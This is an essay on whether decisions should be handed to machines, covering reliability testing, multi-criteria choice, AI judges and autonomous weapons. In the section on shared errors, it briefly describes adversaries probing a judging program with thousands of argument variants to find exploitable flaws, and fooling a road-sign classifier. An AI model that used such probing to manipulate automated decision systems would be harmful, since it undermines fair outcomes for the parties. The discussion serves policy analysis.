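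Tail measures are less extreme, but they disagree with one another. One of them, known in banking as value at risk, is the level of harm that the office will stay within in 95 years out of 100. For the machine this is 80 units, because the failure happens in only 1 year in 100, so the machine wins. Another measure averages the harm over the worst 5% of years. For the machine that is

(0.01 × 20,080 + 0.04 × 80) / 0.05 = 4,080

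units, and the person wins easily. On this measure the machine would do better only if the yearly chance of failure were below 0.03%, a limit twenty times stricter than the 0.6% that expected harm allows. Both measures describe the worst twentieth of outcomes, but the first ignores how bad they are. An office that chose value at risk because it sounded cautious would have chosen a measure that cannot register the one event it feared.

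### How long a test would have to last

In a real office, someone would have to estimate the yearly chance of failure, assumed here to be 1%, probably from a record with no failures. If the chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.6%, this falls to 5% after 498 years. After n years without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three" used in the comparison of the two train brakes. So it takes about 500 failure-free system-years to show with 95% confidence that the machine's yearly chance of failure is below 0.6%.

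Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wanted fellow surgeons to learn this rule. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged major blood vessel. Depending on the number of patients, these series were still compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 in one case and 12 in 100 in another. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to name an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

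The limit is pessimistic by design, so it is unfair to compare it with a best estimate. After 100 years without a failure, the rule puts the machine's yearly chance of failure at no more than 3%. At 3%, its expected harm would be 680 units, but the person's figure of 200 is a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers who use the rule to compare options may mix methods in this way and reach incoherent assessments. A good machine may also fail the test. If its true yearly chance of failure were 0.3%, half the break-even figure, it would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 500 years without a failure.

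The calculation also requires independent observations. Five hundred offices that run the same program for a year accumulate 500 system-years. But if a faulty update would reach all of them on the same morning, those years provide much less evidence than 500 independent ones, and perhaps little more than a single year.

Two papers from 1993 explain how quickly the problem gets worse when a failure would kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them with evidence. For an observer who begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a program will run for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is

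t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So after any period without failure, the program has a one-half chance of lasting as long again. The benefits office would need about 166 years without failure before its estimated chance of failure in the next year fell to 0.6%. This is fewer than the 500 years needed for 95% confidence because it is only a best estimate.

Civil aviation required some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By their formula, an observer with no prior knowledge would have to see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of operation without failure to have an even chance of seeing another billion. Anyone who tests for less time needs other evidence, such as the past success of the same development method. This helps only a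 little, since ten successes in ten projects would give the same observer an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed. A long record is not conclusive either. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Testing more copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

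They also found an exception that fits the benefits office. If a system receives inputs slowly but can answer them quickly, a tester can simulate years of operation in days. The machine could process five hundred years of claims, 5 million in all, in about 174 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster and cheaper computers had made such simulation practical. But the test itself is then open to doubt, including whether its method of judging the answers is reliable. A person who checked every claim at 5 minutes each would need over 400,000 hours. A mass cancellation would be obvious without checking every claim, but a replay of old claims would not include next year's faulty update.

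Littlewood and Strigini claimed only that there are limits to what testing can establish, and that these depend on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. They complained that others had credited them with a fixed limit. When that evidence is insufficient, people can use the system with limited confidence, refuse to use it, or openly accept a less strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regard the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise as a technical finding. The same arithmetic determines how many miles driverless cars must cover before anyone can compare their death rate with that of human drivers.

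### Adding the pair

So far the office has had to choose between the person and the machine, but it could use both. Let the machine propose each decision, and let the person spend two minutes checking it. The pair then needs 342 hours a year. If the person catches 30 of the machine's 80 errors and notices a mass cancellation after one week instead of four, the expected harm is

50 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 100.

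On harm, the pair now beats either member alone. That result depends on the person catching the machine's errors, and the two may make some of the same errors. Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. If each of three versions failed on one input in a million, and they failed independently, two would fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that another may fail there too. A claim with a missing page and two different addresses might similarly mislead both the machine and the clerk.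 If the person caught no errors, the pair would do as much harm as the machine alone and take forty times as long, so the machine would dominate it.

A third criterion is whether an applicant receives an adequate explanation. In this example, again with invented figures, the person explains 90% of decisions adequately and the machine 60%. The pair manages only 50%, because after a joint decision it is often unclear whether the clerk's reason or the machine's determined the outcome.

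| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Machine (8.3 hours) | Pair (342 hours) | Person (833 hours) |
| Expected harm | Pair (100 units) | Person (200 units) | Machine (280 units) |
| Explanation | Person (90%) | Machine (60%) | Pair (50%) |

An office that did not want to weigh the criteria against each other might choose whichever option is better on most of them. But the machine beats the pair on speed and explanation, the pair beats the person on speed and harm, and the person beats the machine on harm and explanation, so every option loses to another. If the office compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the comparisons can choose the result.

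### Arrow's theorem and comparable scales

One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid the cycle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, in one important sense, none can. He was studying how a society might turn its members' rankings of several options into a single ranking. Okasha noticed that choosing by several criteria has the same form, with each criterion in the place of a voter. His subject was the choice between scientific theories by their accuracy, simplicity and other virtues, but the conditions carry over to the office:

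1. The rule must produce an overall ranking whatever order each criterion puts the options in.
2. If every criterion ranks one option above another, the overall ranking must do so too.
3. The overall order of two options may depend only on how each criterion orders those two.
4. No criterion may be a dictator, so that whenever it ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does the same.

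Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting between criteria fails because a cycle is not a ranking. Awarding 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place gives all three options in the office 3 points, and it breaks the third condition. If the pair became slower than the person, the person would rise to 4 points and overtake the machine, although neither had changed. Absolute priority for safety meets the first three conditions but makes harm a dictator. With only two options, the difficulty disappears because no cycle is possible, and the majority of criteria favours the person over the machine. Okasha does not think this helps much, because scientists often have more than two theories to choose from. The office now has three options as well.

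The more promising escape comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that Arrow's rules receive very little information. A ranking by speed contains the fact that the machine is faster than the pair, but not that it is forty times faster. Adding the amounts is not enough if they remain incomparable from one criterion to the next. But if the office can also say how a loss on one criterion compares with a loss on another, there are rules that meet all of Arrow's conditions. A weighted sum is one of them. Here are the totals for three sets of exchange rates, with hours and unexplained decisions converted into units of harm:

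| One hour | One unexplained decision | Person | Machine | Pair | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 293 | 321 | 184 | Pair |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,043 | 328 | 492 | Machine |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 383 | 681 | 634 | Person |

Each set of rates gives a proper ranking, but each puts a different option first. Okasha reaches the same conclusion about science. The historian Thomas Kuhn had argued that no single procedure for choosing between theories is correct, because reasonable scientists weight the criteria differently. Arrow's theorem suggests that no procedure is acceptable at all. Measuring the criteria on comparable scales avoids Arrow's result, but it allows many acceptable procedures with no neutral way to choose between them, which is the problem Kuhn described.

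The office can also rank the machine and the person without explicit exchange rates, by multiplying hours, units of harm and unexplained decisions together. All three have a natural zero and cannot be negative, so one can compare percentage changes, and the ranking stays the same whether the office counts in hours or minutes. The machine wins easily because it saves 99% of the person's time. But the rule assumes that halving the time exactly makes up for doubling the harm, and it is hard to see why that should be the right trade for households without money.

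Philosophers still dispute how well Arrow's theorem fits this kind of choice. Some object to the first condition, because certain criteria can order the options in only a few ways. Others look for a method that uses more information than rankings but less than full numerical scales. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes using the same verbal grades on every criterion, and *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) also uses grades. An office might find it easier to call the person's speed "poor" and the machine's explanations "fair" than to put a number on either. It would still have to compare criteria, by judging that "poor" is equally bad for speed and for safety.

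### When neither option seems better

Precise exchange rates may also not exist. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall, but it also seems wrong to call them exactly equal. Her small-improvement argument is that if they were equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, and he does not seem to be.

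The manager of the benefits office could be in the same position. She knows all the figures, and she finds neither the person nor the machine better overall. Then an engineer cuts the machine's time from 3 seconds a claim to 2.9, which saves about 17 minutes a year. If the person and the machine had been equally good, this saving would make the machine better. But she is no surer than before that the machine is better. So it seems the machine was neither better nor worse than the person, nor equally good.

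Chang denies that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, because both can be compared with a very bad artist. If we improve the bad artist in small steps until he is as good as Mozart, no single step seems large enough to make him incomparable with Michelangelo. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls "parity". Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". One can "prove" in the same way that a single grain of sand is a heap, by starting with a heap and removing one grain at a time.

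Vagueness may also explain the small-improvement argument. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and there may be no exact point at which a machine becomes better overall than a person. Seventeen minutes would then be too small a difference to move the machine out of the borderline range. Chang has since granted that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She replies that vagueness and parity feel different once someone settles the case by stipulation. If we stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, nothing is left to discover, but if the manager stipulates that the machine counts as better, it still seems a real question whether it is. This favours parity, but it rests on an impression that a defender of vagueness may not share.

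A simpler reply is that one option is better, or they are equal, and the manager does not know which. This is very plausible for harm, where the answer could depend on whether the chance of failure is 0.5% or 0.7%. It is less plausible for the overall comparison, because she is still uncertain when she has every figure. For the reply to hold there, she must not know the correct exchange rate between hours and hardship, and it is not obvious that one exists.

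The difference affects what she should do next. If she lacks knowledge, it may be worth delaying the decision to gather evidence or think longer. If "better overall" is vague, the office can choose an exchange rate between the measures from the range the phrase leaves open, and apply it consistently. If the options are on a par, neither choice is a mistake, and nobody can demand that she hand over the decision on the grounds that the machine is better.

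Parity also creates a trap in the dominance rule. People often state the rule with "not worse" in place of "at least as good", and Hedden shows in *Parity and Pareto* that this wording leads to cycles. Imagine two friends for whom the beach and the mountains are on a par, with or without a free breakfast, though each would prefer the same holiday with breakfast. Compare these four arrangements:

| | First friend | Second friend |
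|---|---|---|
| A | Beach with breakfast | Beach |
| B | Beach | Mountains with breakfast |
| C | Mountains with breakfast | Mountains |
| D | Mountains | Beach with breakfast |

Holiday A is better than B for the first friend and not worse for the second, so the loosely worded rule ranks A above B. By the same reasoning, it ranks B above C, C above D, and D above A. If we replace "not worse" with "at least as good", the rule ranks none of the four above another, because a holiday on a par with another is neither better than it nor equally good.

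## Whether better performance is reason enough to delegate

### Weizenbaum's objection

Some people hold that computers should never make certain decisions, however well they might make them. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued this about the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. He accepted that a computer could decide a court case, as a tossed coin could, and might sometimes reach the right result. But he thought it would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", because a computer's intelligence must be alien to human concerns. For these tasks, he rejected the second premise of the argument for delegation, that whoever performs a task better should decide it.

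Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may know nothing about a village's customs but still be the best person there to treat an infection. Similarly, a computer that will never catch an infection might be very good at choosing the treatment. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous, because it could mean a computer's internal workings or the reasons it offers. He argued that Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either. A computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

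This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a computer must be an incompetent judge. But Weizenbaum had already allowed that some of its decisions might be correct, and he objected to giving it the task at all. Moor separated the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many Americans may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only the person elected has the power. He also conceded that there may be good reasons to refuse power to an outsider. Showing that a computer is competent therefore doesn't settle whether it should be given power, and Moor addressed that question by looking at the consequences of handing decisions over.

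### Records and justifications

Moor thought that a computer's ability at an intellectual task was a matter of fact that people could gather evidence about. For most tasks, nobody in 1979 knew whether computers would ever match people, and he criticised both enthusiasts and sceptics for claiming to know. The program DENDRAL could match the best chemists at identifying certain families of molecules from laboratory data, but it was a novice or worse at most other chemistry.

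The best evidence of competence depends on how clearly people can judge a decision right or wrong. The standards for betting on horses are clear, because a horse either wins or doesn't. If a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that she can't explain how. The standards for choosing a career or grading essays are fuzzy. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades, but a colleague can check his justification for each one. Moor would therefore judge competence mainly by track record where standards are clear, and rely more on justifications as standards become fuzzier.

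Court rulings and psychiatric judgements fall under fuzzy standards, so this was also part of his answer to Weizenbaum. His model was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Experts sometimes disagree about the right treatment, so that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have accepted a colleague's recommendation.

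A program's justifications are weaker evidence of how it decides than they were in MYCIN's time. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that had produced its advice. A modern language model can write equally fluent cases for and against a treatment, and neither case has to describe how the model reached its answer. Someone who checks such a justification can learn whether the argument is sound, but learns much less about how the model will decide the next case.

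Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, doubted that any test could show a special-purpose system was fit to act unsupervised. Where failures are rare and very costly, as with a system that launches nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, nobody can run a realistic trial. Simulations don't solve this, because their designers describe each situation in the same terms they used to specify the system, and so leave out the same things. People can safely leave a thermostat alone because temperature is almost always the only relevant fact. In 1960, by contrast, an American missile-warning system worked exactly as specified but raised an alert because its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon.

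Thompson concluded that complex tasks with serious consequences require something like general human intelligence, which can recognise when a normally irrelevant fact has become relevant. He saw no reliable test for that either. People assume that doctors and pilots have it without testing them. Applied strictly, his standard would exclude almost every system more complicated than a thermostat, but he didn't apply it strictly. He thought automatic control of the electricity grid was probably worth the risk, despite a large power failure in 1965, because such failures killed few people. This is more reasonable, because people should demand more evidence when a failure would be worse. Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards doesn't take the severity of a failure into account.

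### Three dubious maxims

Even a competent computer might be the wrong choice to make a decision. Moor considered three simple rules for such cases and called them "dubious maxims" because each sounds sensible but has a counterexample.

Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make diagnoses if that would save many lives, even if people would rather decide for themselves. This argument conflicts with the maxim that computers should never make a decision that people want to make. The maxim is easier to defend when delegating brings no benefit. A computer that chose which shoe someone put on first, for example, would take away a small freedom and give nothing worthwhile in return.

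Another proposed rule is that computers should never make a decision that people can make more competently. Moor answered that some factory work and long space journeys may be so boring or dangerous that it is better to spare people from them, even if the computer decides somewhat less well. So a computer doesn't have to perform better than a person for delegation to be right.

The maxim he found most reasonable was that computers should never make a decision that people can't override. As a counterexample, he imagined that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, while computers drive more efficiently and with far fewer deaths, injuries and damaged cars. In this scenario, accidents also soar whenever people override the computer. He thought there would then be a persuasive argument for taking away the override.

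In this example the computer is both more efficient and safer, so nobody has to choose between efficiency and safety. Moor also left out common-cause failures, which could change the answer. Suppose overrides cause 45 more deaths a year than they prevent in ordinary traffic, and a faulty update would kill 2,000 people if nobody could override it but 1,000 if drivers could. Removing the override would then save lives on average only if the yearly chance of such an update were below 4.5%.

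Moor replaced the maxims with an instrumental approach, in which people ask in each situation whether a computer's decisions would better promote their values. He worried that economic pressure would discourage them from asking. A company might announce that a computer had decided to lay off 20% of the staff when the computer had only identified the 20% with the least seniority. Nobody can sue a computer, so he thought people must keep asking what it is competent to do, how that competence has been shown, and why it should decide. An IBM slide from the same year, reproduced in Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), went further, stating that a computer must never make a management decision because it cannot be held accountable. This does not follow if a manager stays accountable for delegating the decision.

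### Whether people can keep the choice of values

Moor set one limit, which was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. These goals include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking truth. People judge other decisions by these goals, and by definition there is nothing more basic by which to judge the goals themselves, so a computer could have no record of choosing them well. Moor thought this limit would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic values.

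Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people cannot keep computers from choosing values, because values are so intertwined with the decisions computers make. If so, many ordinary decisions, including how fast to drive, will test Moor's limit.

Suppose a driverless car has to travel a mile of residential street with parked cars on both sides. The trip takes two minutes at 30 miles an hour and three at 20. Suppose also that the chance of seriously injuring a child is 4 in 100 million at the higher speed and 1 in 100 million at the lower. Driving at 30 saves one minute and adds 3 in 100 million to the risk, which is one more injured child for about every 63 years of travel time saved. Choosing between the two speeds means deciding, at least implicitly, whether 63 years of people's time is worth more than preventing the injury, and choosing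 any other speed involves the same kind of trade-off between time and harm.

If engineers wrote that rate into the program, the car is applying a priority that people set, and it stays within Moor's limit. But the car may have learned its speed from recordings of human drivers, in which case nobody chose the rate. Or engineers may have trained it by trial and error in a simulator, with one penalty for each second of delay and another for each collision. They chose both penalties, but perhaps only to make the training work, without realising that they were also deciding how much delay to accept to avoid injuring a child.

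The priority "life matters more than convenience" is compatible with both 20 and 30 miles an hour. If Moor treated a particular speed as only an application of that priority, the program would still make the choice that people on the street care about. If Moor's limit also covers each exchange rate, such as the one between speed and harm, it forbids much more than Moor expected. The limit is more useful as a demand on people than as a boundary between two kinds of decision. Someone with the authority should set the rate between speed and harm, or at least find out what rate a trained system uses and approve it. A city could do this for a car on a residential street, but it would be much harder for a program that handles thousands of different tasks.

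Moor assumed that people will want to keep the choice between their values. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that they should sometimes be glad to lose that choice. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Danaher calls such a choice tragic because any decision sacrifices something that still has a moral claim. People cope by telling themselves that the choice was easy, by bearing the burden, or by passing it to someone else. Delegating to a machine may do less harm than these because nobody has to carry the burden, provided we accept a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody is responsible.

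This reason for delegating does not depend on the machine deciding better. Danaher limits the claim to some cases and acknowledges that the burden may return when people design the machine. A committee that writes a triage rule must decide how much age should count, and its choice will affect every later patient. The burden may also do some good, since a doctor who dreads choosing between two patients has a strong reason to look for another ventilator.

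### Deferring without giving up control

Few people would call it irrational to trust a surgeon. Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, argues that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether it belongs to a person or a computer, but can't reasonably give up responsibility for background oversight. They must check, at least from time to time, whether the expert is working as they authorised, and be ready to withdraw the authority if it isn't.

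This condition is compatible with Moor's cars. Passengers might be unable to override a car during a trip, but the city could examine the crash record each year and suspend the company's licence. People would then have given up control of individual decisions but kept control over who makes them. Neither the passengers nor the city could stop a bad decision in progress. Periodic review therefore suits harms that people can repair or that build up slowly, but it is a poor safeguard against a single failure that kills thousands.

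Review also requires people who can still judge the work. Kuflik warns that programs will magnify our fallibility if we rely on them so much that we lose touch with the human experience behind their design. Suppose a hospital lets a program set every drug dose, and fifteen years later the last pharmacist who used to set them retires. The hospital can still compare the program's doses with last year's, but it may have nobody who can tell whether last year's were right. Keeping enough people in practice costs money, and an efficiency comparison that omits this cost makes delegation look cheaper than it is.

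Kuflik's other reservation concerns tasks that lose their point when someone else does them, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword. A program might solve the crossword in a second, but that is no reason to hand it over, because the solver wanted to solve it. With the present, the friend may also care who chose it. The objection isn't about reliability, so a better machine would not remove it. It also applies to delegating to people, since paying a neighbour to solve the crossword would be just as pointless. This limits the second premise, but probably only narrowly. Hardly anyone works out their own income tax for the experience, for example. It is much less obvious whether a court hearing is more like a tax return or like a present, where it can matter who does the task.

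### A blind contest for judges

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposes that we judge a decision-maker by its results and ignore the process behind them. He was writing about a hypothetical program, when no program could yet write a persuasive legal opinion of much complexity. Researchers have since run experiments with AI judges, but Volokh's main question is what people would be entitled to conclude if a program outperformed human judges.

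His test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program competes against, say, ten average human performers on ten tasks. When there is no objective measure of success, a panel of about ten experts grades the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer, because that is whom it would replace. The relevant average depends on the post, so a program proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges rather than ordinary trial judges.

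For questions of law, the panel would grade opinions by whether they persuade its members that the result is correct, and admiring an opinion's craft would not be enough. A program that can write persuasive arguments for a lawyer could write one for each possible outcome of a case and then choose the strongest. For questions of fact, Volokh's test uses recordings of witnesses in cases where the organisers know what really happened. In Moor's terms, the standard is clear for questions of fact and fuzzy for questions of law.

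A program that passed could move from drafting opinions to deciding cases, just as a junior lawyer becomes a partner when the firm no longer needs to check each piece of work. Volokh suggests trying this first in arbitration between businesses that agree to it. Using it in courts would require constitutional changes. He states his version of the second premise most plainly in *Chief Justice Robots*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy blog that includes a draft of the article's conclusion. He writes there that whether we should use AI judges depends "chiefly on the empirical question" of whether their opinions reliably persuade the evaluators we have chosen.

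The numbers in his test are only illustrations, but they would be far too small for a real one. After ten cases without a grave error, one can be 95% confident only that the program makes such errors in fewer than about 26% of cases. More cases would fix this, but the persuasion test has a more basic problem, which is that an opinion can persuade its readers and still be wrong. Suppose the same program writes one opinion for the plaintiff and another for the defendant, and organisers show them to separate panels. If the first convinces 80% of its readers and the second 75%, a persuasive opinion from this program is very weak evidence of who should win. A better test would give every evaluator the best opinion for each side.

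Volokh accepts part of this. When a ruling depends on predicting how a new rule will affect people, he says, a program might win only because its predictions appeal to evaluators who are themselves bad at predicting. He still thinks persuasion is the best available measure, since we have nothing better for choosing human judges. That is a fair reply when the alternative is an ordinary judge, but it is less convincing if the program is much more persuasive than any judge, because trusting a convincing opinion might then no longer work as tolerably well as it does with people.

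### Reasons, legitimacy and shared errors

One objection to AI judges is that judging means following rules, which a machine cannot really do because it has not grown up among the people whose practices give those rules meaning. Volokh answers by imagining two AI judges. Hal applies rules its programmers wrote, while Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against past cases. If experts find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal.

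He says the same about compassion. A machine may be incapable of compassion, but people who want compassionate judgments can ask the panel to grade for compassion. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* rejects this approach. Its objection is that a computer which has never felt pain cannot understand why torture is wrong, not that computers will make morally worse decisions. This is probably the best modern statement of what Weizenbaum feared. But a lenient sentence benefits a defendant whether or not the judge understood suffering. Anyone who objects to the sentence itself must think the defendant was owed a judge's understanding as well as a fair result.

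Another worry is that a machine's written explanation may not describe how it reached its decision. Volokh admits this but replies that the same is often true of people, who react to a witness and find their reasons afterwards. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that it can be true even of an ideal judge. Suppose a judge is unsure which of two theories of law is correct, and rules for the plaintiff because both support that result. Her published opinion may give a single line of argument and never mention the doubt that guided her. Requiring explanations to match the real reasoning is therefore no reason to prefer human judges. Lawyers can question a human judge's reasons on appeal, but they could do the same with a machine's.

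Volokh concedes more on legitimacy. Some people believe that human dignity requires another human being to hear their case, and he accepts that public rejection of AI judges may be reason enough not to have them, even if the public's reasons are poor. He expects attitudes to change, as they did towards in vitro fertilisation, which had 26% approval in an American poll in 1969 and 60% in another poll in 1978. But people have grown used to bad practices too, so acceptance doesn't prove that a practice was legitimate all along. His stronger point is that courts are already slow and too expensive for many people, who gain little from a right to a hearing before a human judge if they can't afford one.

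Volokh takes shared errors more seriously than any other practical problem. One program might decide every case in a state, so whoever hacked it would gain far more than by bribing one judge. The program might also have a flaw that a lawyer could trigger with particular words. Volokh mentions a road-sign program that mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign. If anyone could run the judging program, a wealthy litigant could try thousands of versions of an argument to find one that exploited a flaw. But outside groups could use the same access to look for bias, for instance by changing only the defendant's race and running the case again, which nobody can reliably do with a human judge.

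For factual questions, Volokh suggests a panel of programs from different companies, which would have to agree or nearly agree. This would help, but programs that had learned from the same past cases would probably share some of their mistakes. Human judges share prejudices too, but Volokh admits that we know roughly what kinds of error they make, and don't know how likely a program is to make a serious mistake because of a few words. He concludes that these dangers should not rule out AI judges. His contest would not measure these dangers, though, because nobody in it is trying to cheat. A program could win the contest and still be unfit to decide cases in which the parties could gain millions by misleading it.

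### When nobody is sure what "better" is

Cox writes that critics of machine decisions usually appeal to bias, dignity or the right to an explanation. Defenders usually reply that people can be biased and that human officials can treat applicants as numbers too. They conclude that these objections show at most a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument. She points out that its defenders do not always say whether "better" means better on average, consistently better or better in important cases.

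Her main objection is that people often do not know what a better decision would be, even when they have all the facts. She calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do. It differs from disagreement because a person choosing alone can have it. It also differs from the value alignment problem. In a children's programme she cites, the children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the rubbish. The children knew what they wanted but described it badly, whereas a judge with normative uncertainty doesn't yet know what to ask for.

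The usual response is to pick the most plausible theory and build the machine to follow it. Cox thinks this is irrational and gives two cases to show why. In one, the favoured theory allows a ruling for either side, while a rival theory, which has nearly an even chance of being right, allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows the favoured theory might rule for the defendant, although ruling for the plaintiff would be correct on both. The other case depends on what is at stake:

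| Ruling | If the first theory is right (90% likely) | If the second theory is right (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| For the plaintiff | Minor mistake | Correct |
| For the defendant | Correct | Huge mistake |

A machine that follows only the first theory rules for the defendant. If we count the minor mistake as 1 and the huge one as 50, the expected severity of the mistake is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for that ruling and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for a ruling in favor of the plaintiff. Following the more probable theory is therefore the worse gamble whenever the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one. This calculation works only if we can compare mistakes across the two theories. Cox warns that we often can't, and she does not claim to have a general solution.

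This is a strong objection to a machine with a single fixed goal, but it doesn't show that people should decide instead. Engineers could try to build a program that weighs several theories, and Cox notes that some researchers are working on machines that remain uncertain about their objectives. She also suggests that machines may help judges think through normative questions. Her comparison also favours people, because the judge in it responds rationally to doubt. Volokh compares machines with the average judge, who may also just follow a favourite theory.

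Cox would ask how much to decide at once, rather than whether the person or the machine decides better. She compares this to choosing between a weekly meal plan and ordering each dish separately. Handing decisions to a machine usually means fixing one approach for many cases. That suits driving, where there is no time to reflect and even people rely on rules prepared in advance, such as not swerving for squirrels. A rule for squirrels works badly with kangaroos, but if kangaroos are rare enough, a car that handles them badly may still be the better choice overall. In court, the unusual case may be the one that needs fresh thought. Cox doesn't claim to know which decisions should be settled in advance and which should be made case by case, but her distinction explains how someone can reasonably accept a driverless car and refuse an AI judge, even if each beats the average person by the same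 margin.

### Autonomous weapons

The second premise is hardest to assess for weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval, because these are decisions to kill, even if making them better could save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that such weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers actually do in battle, since a machine does not have to protect itself and does not shoot out of fear or anger. A UN review conference in November 2026 is due to consider what rules should apply to these weapons.

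The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that nobody could be responsible for what such a weapon did. As Danaher summarises the argument, using it would undermine the principles of just war, so armies should not be allowed to do so. Others reply that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, much as they are for subordinates or trained animals. A law could also make the commander answerable in advance for every attack. That would give victims someone to sue or put on trial, but it would not make her deserve blame for an attack she could not have foreseen.

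Peter Asaro, another philosopher, holds that people must not let a machine decide to kill, because that decision requires human judgement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, an objection that would stand even if the weapon never broke a rule. Many people would be disturbed by a soldier who shot only lawful targets but did it because he enjoyed killing. That suggests that reasons matter in war as well as results, but it does not show how much. Suppose soldiers would kill 30 civilians while capturing a town and machines would kill 10. A family living there could reasonably choose the machines and care very little about anyone's motives. Anyone who wanted to forbid the machines would have to explain to that family why acting for the right reasons was worth 20 more deaths.

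Nobody is likely to have such exact figures, however. Some violations of the laws of war are clear, but the standards for judging whether an attack caused too much harm to civilians for its military value are vague. A record of good decisions in one war might also be a poor guide to the next, because the enemy will have studied the weapon and looked for ways to deceive it. If all units carry the same software, a successful deception could work against all of them.

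In discussing the launch of nuclear missiles on warning, Thompson doubted that any system, whether human, machine or a combination of the two, could rationally be required to decide within eight minutes whether an attack was under way and to launch missiles in reply. Comparing officers with a program would show which performed better, but even the better one might be far too unreliable to have that power.

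## Experiments and records from the courts

### A war-crimes appeal

Researchers have given language models cases that human judges had already decided in experiments. The researchers change one feature of a case and see whether the decision changes. These tests are simpler than Volokh's blind contest.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, had designed the test for American federal judges, who spent 55 minutes on it. Different judges read different versions of the case, which varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a precedent.

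The judges' decisions varied strongly with how sympathetic the defendant was and showed no clear link to the precedent, although law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. GPT-4o's decisions varied strongly with the precedent and showed no clear link to sympathy. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) found the same pattern as GPT-4o's when they gave the case to 91 elite American law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

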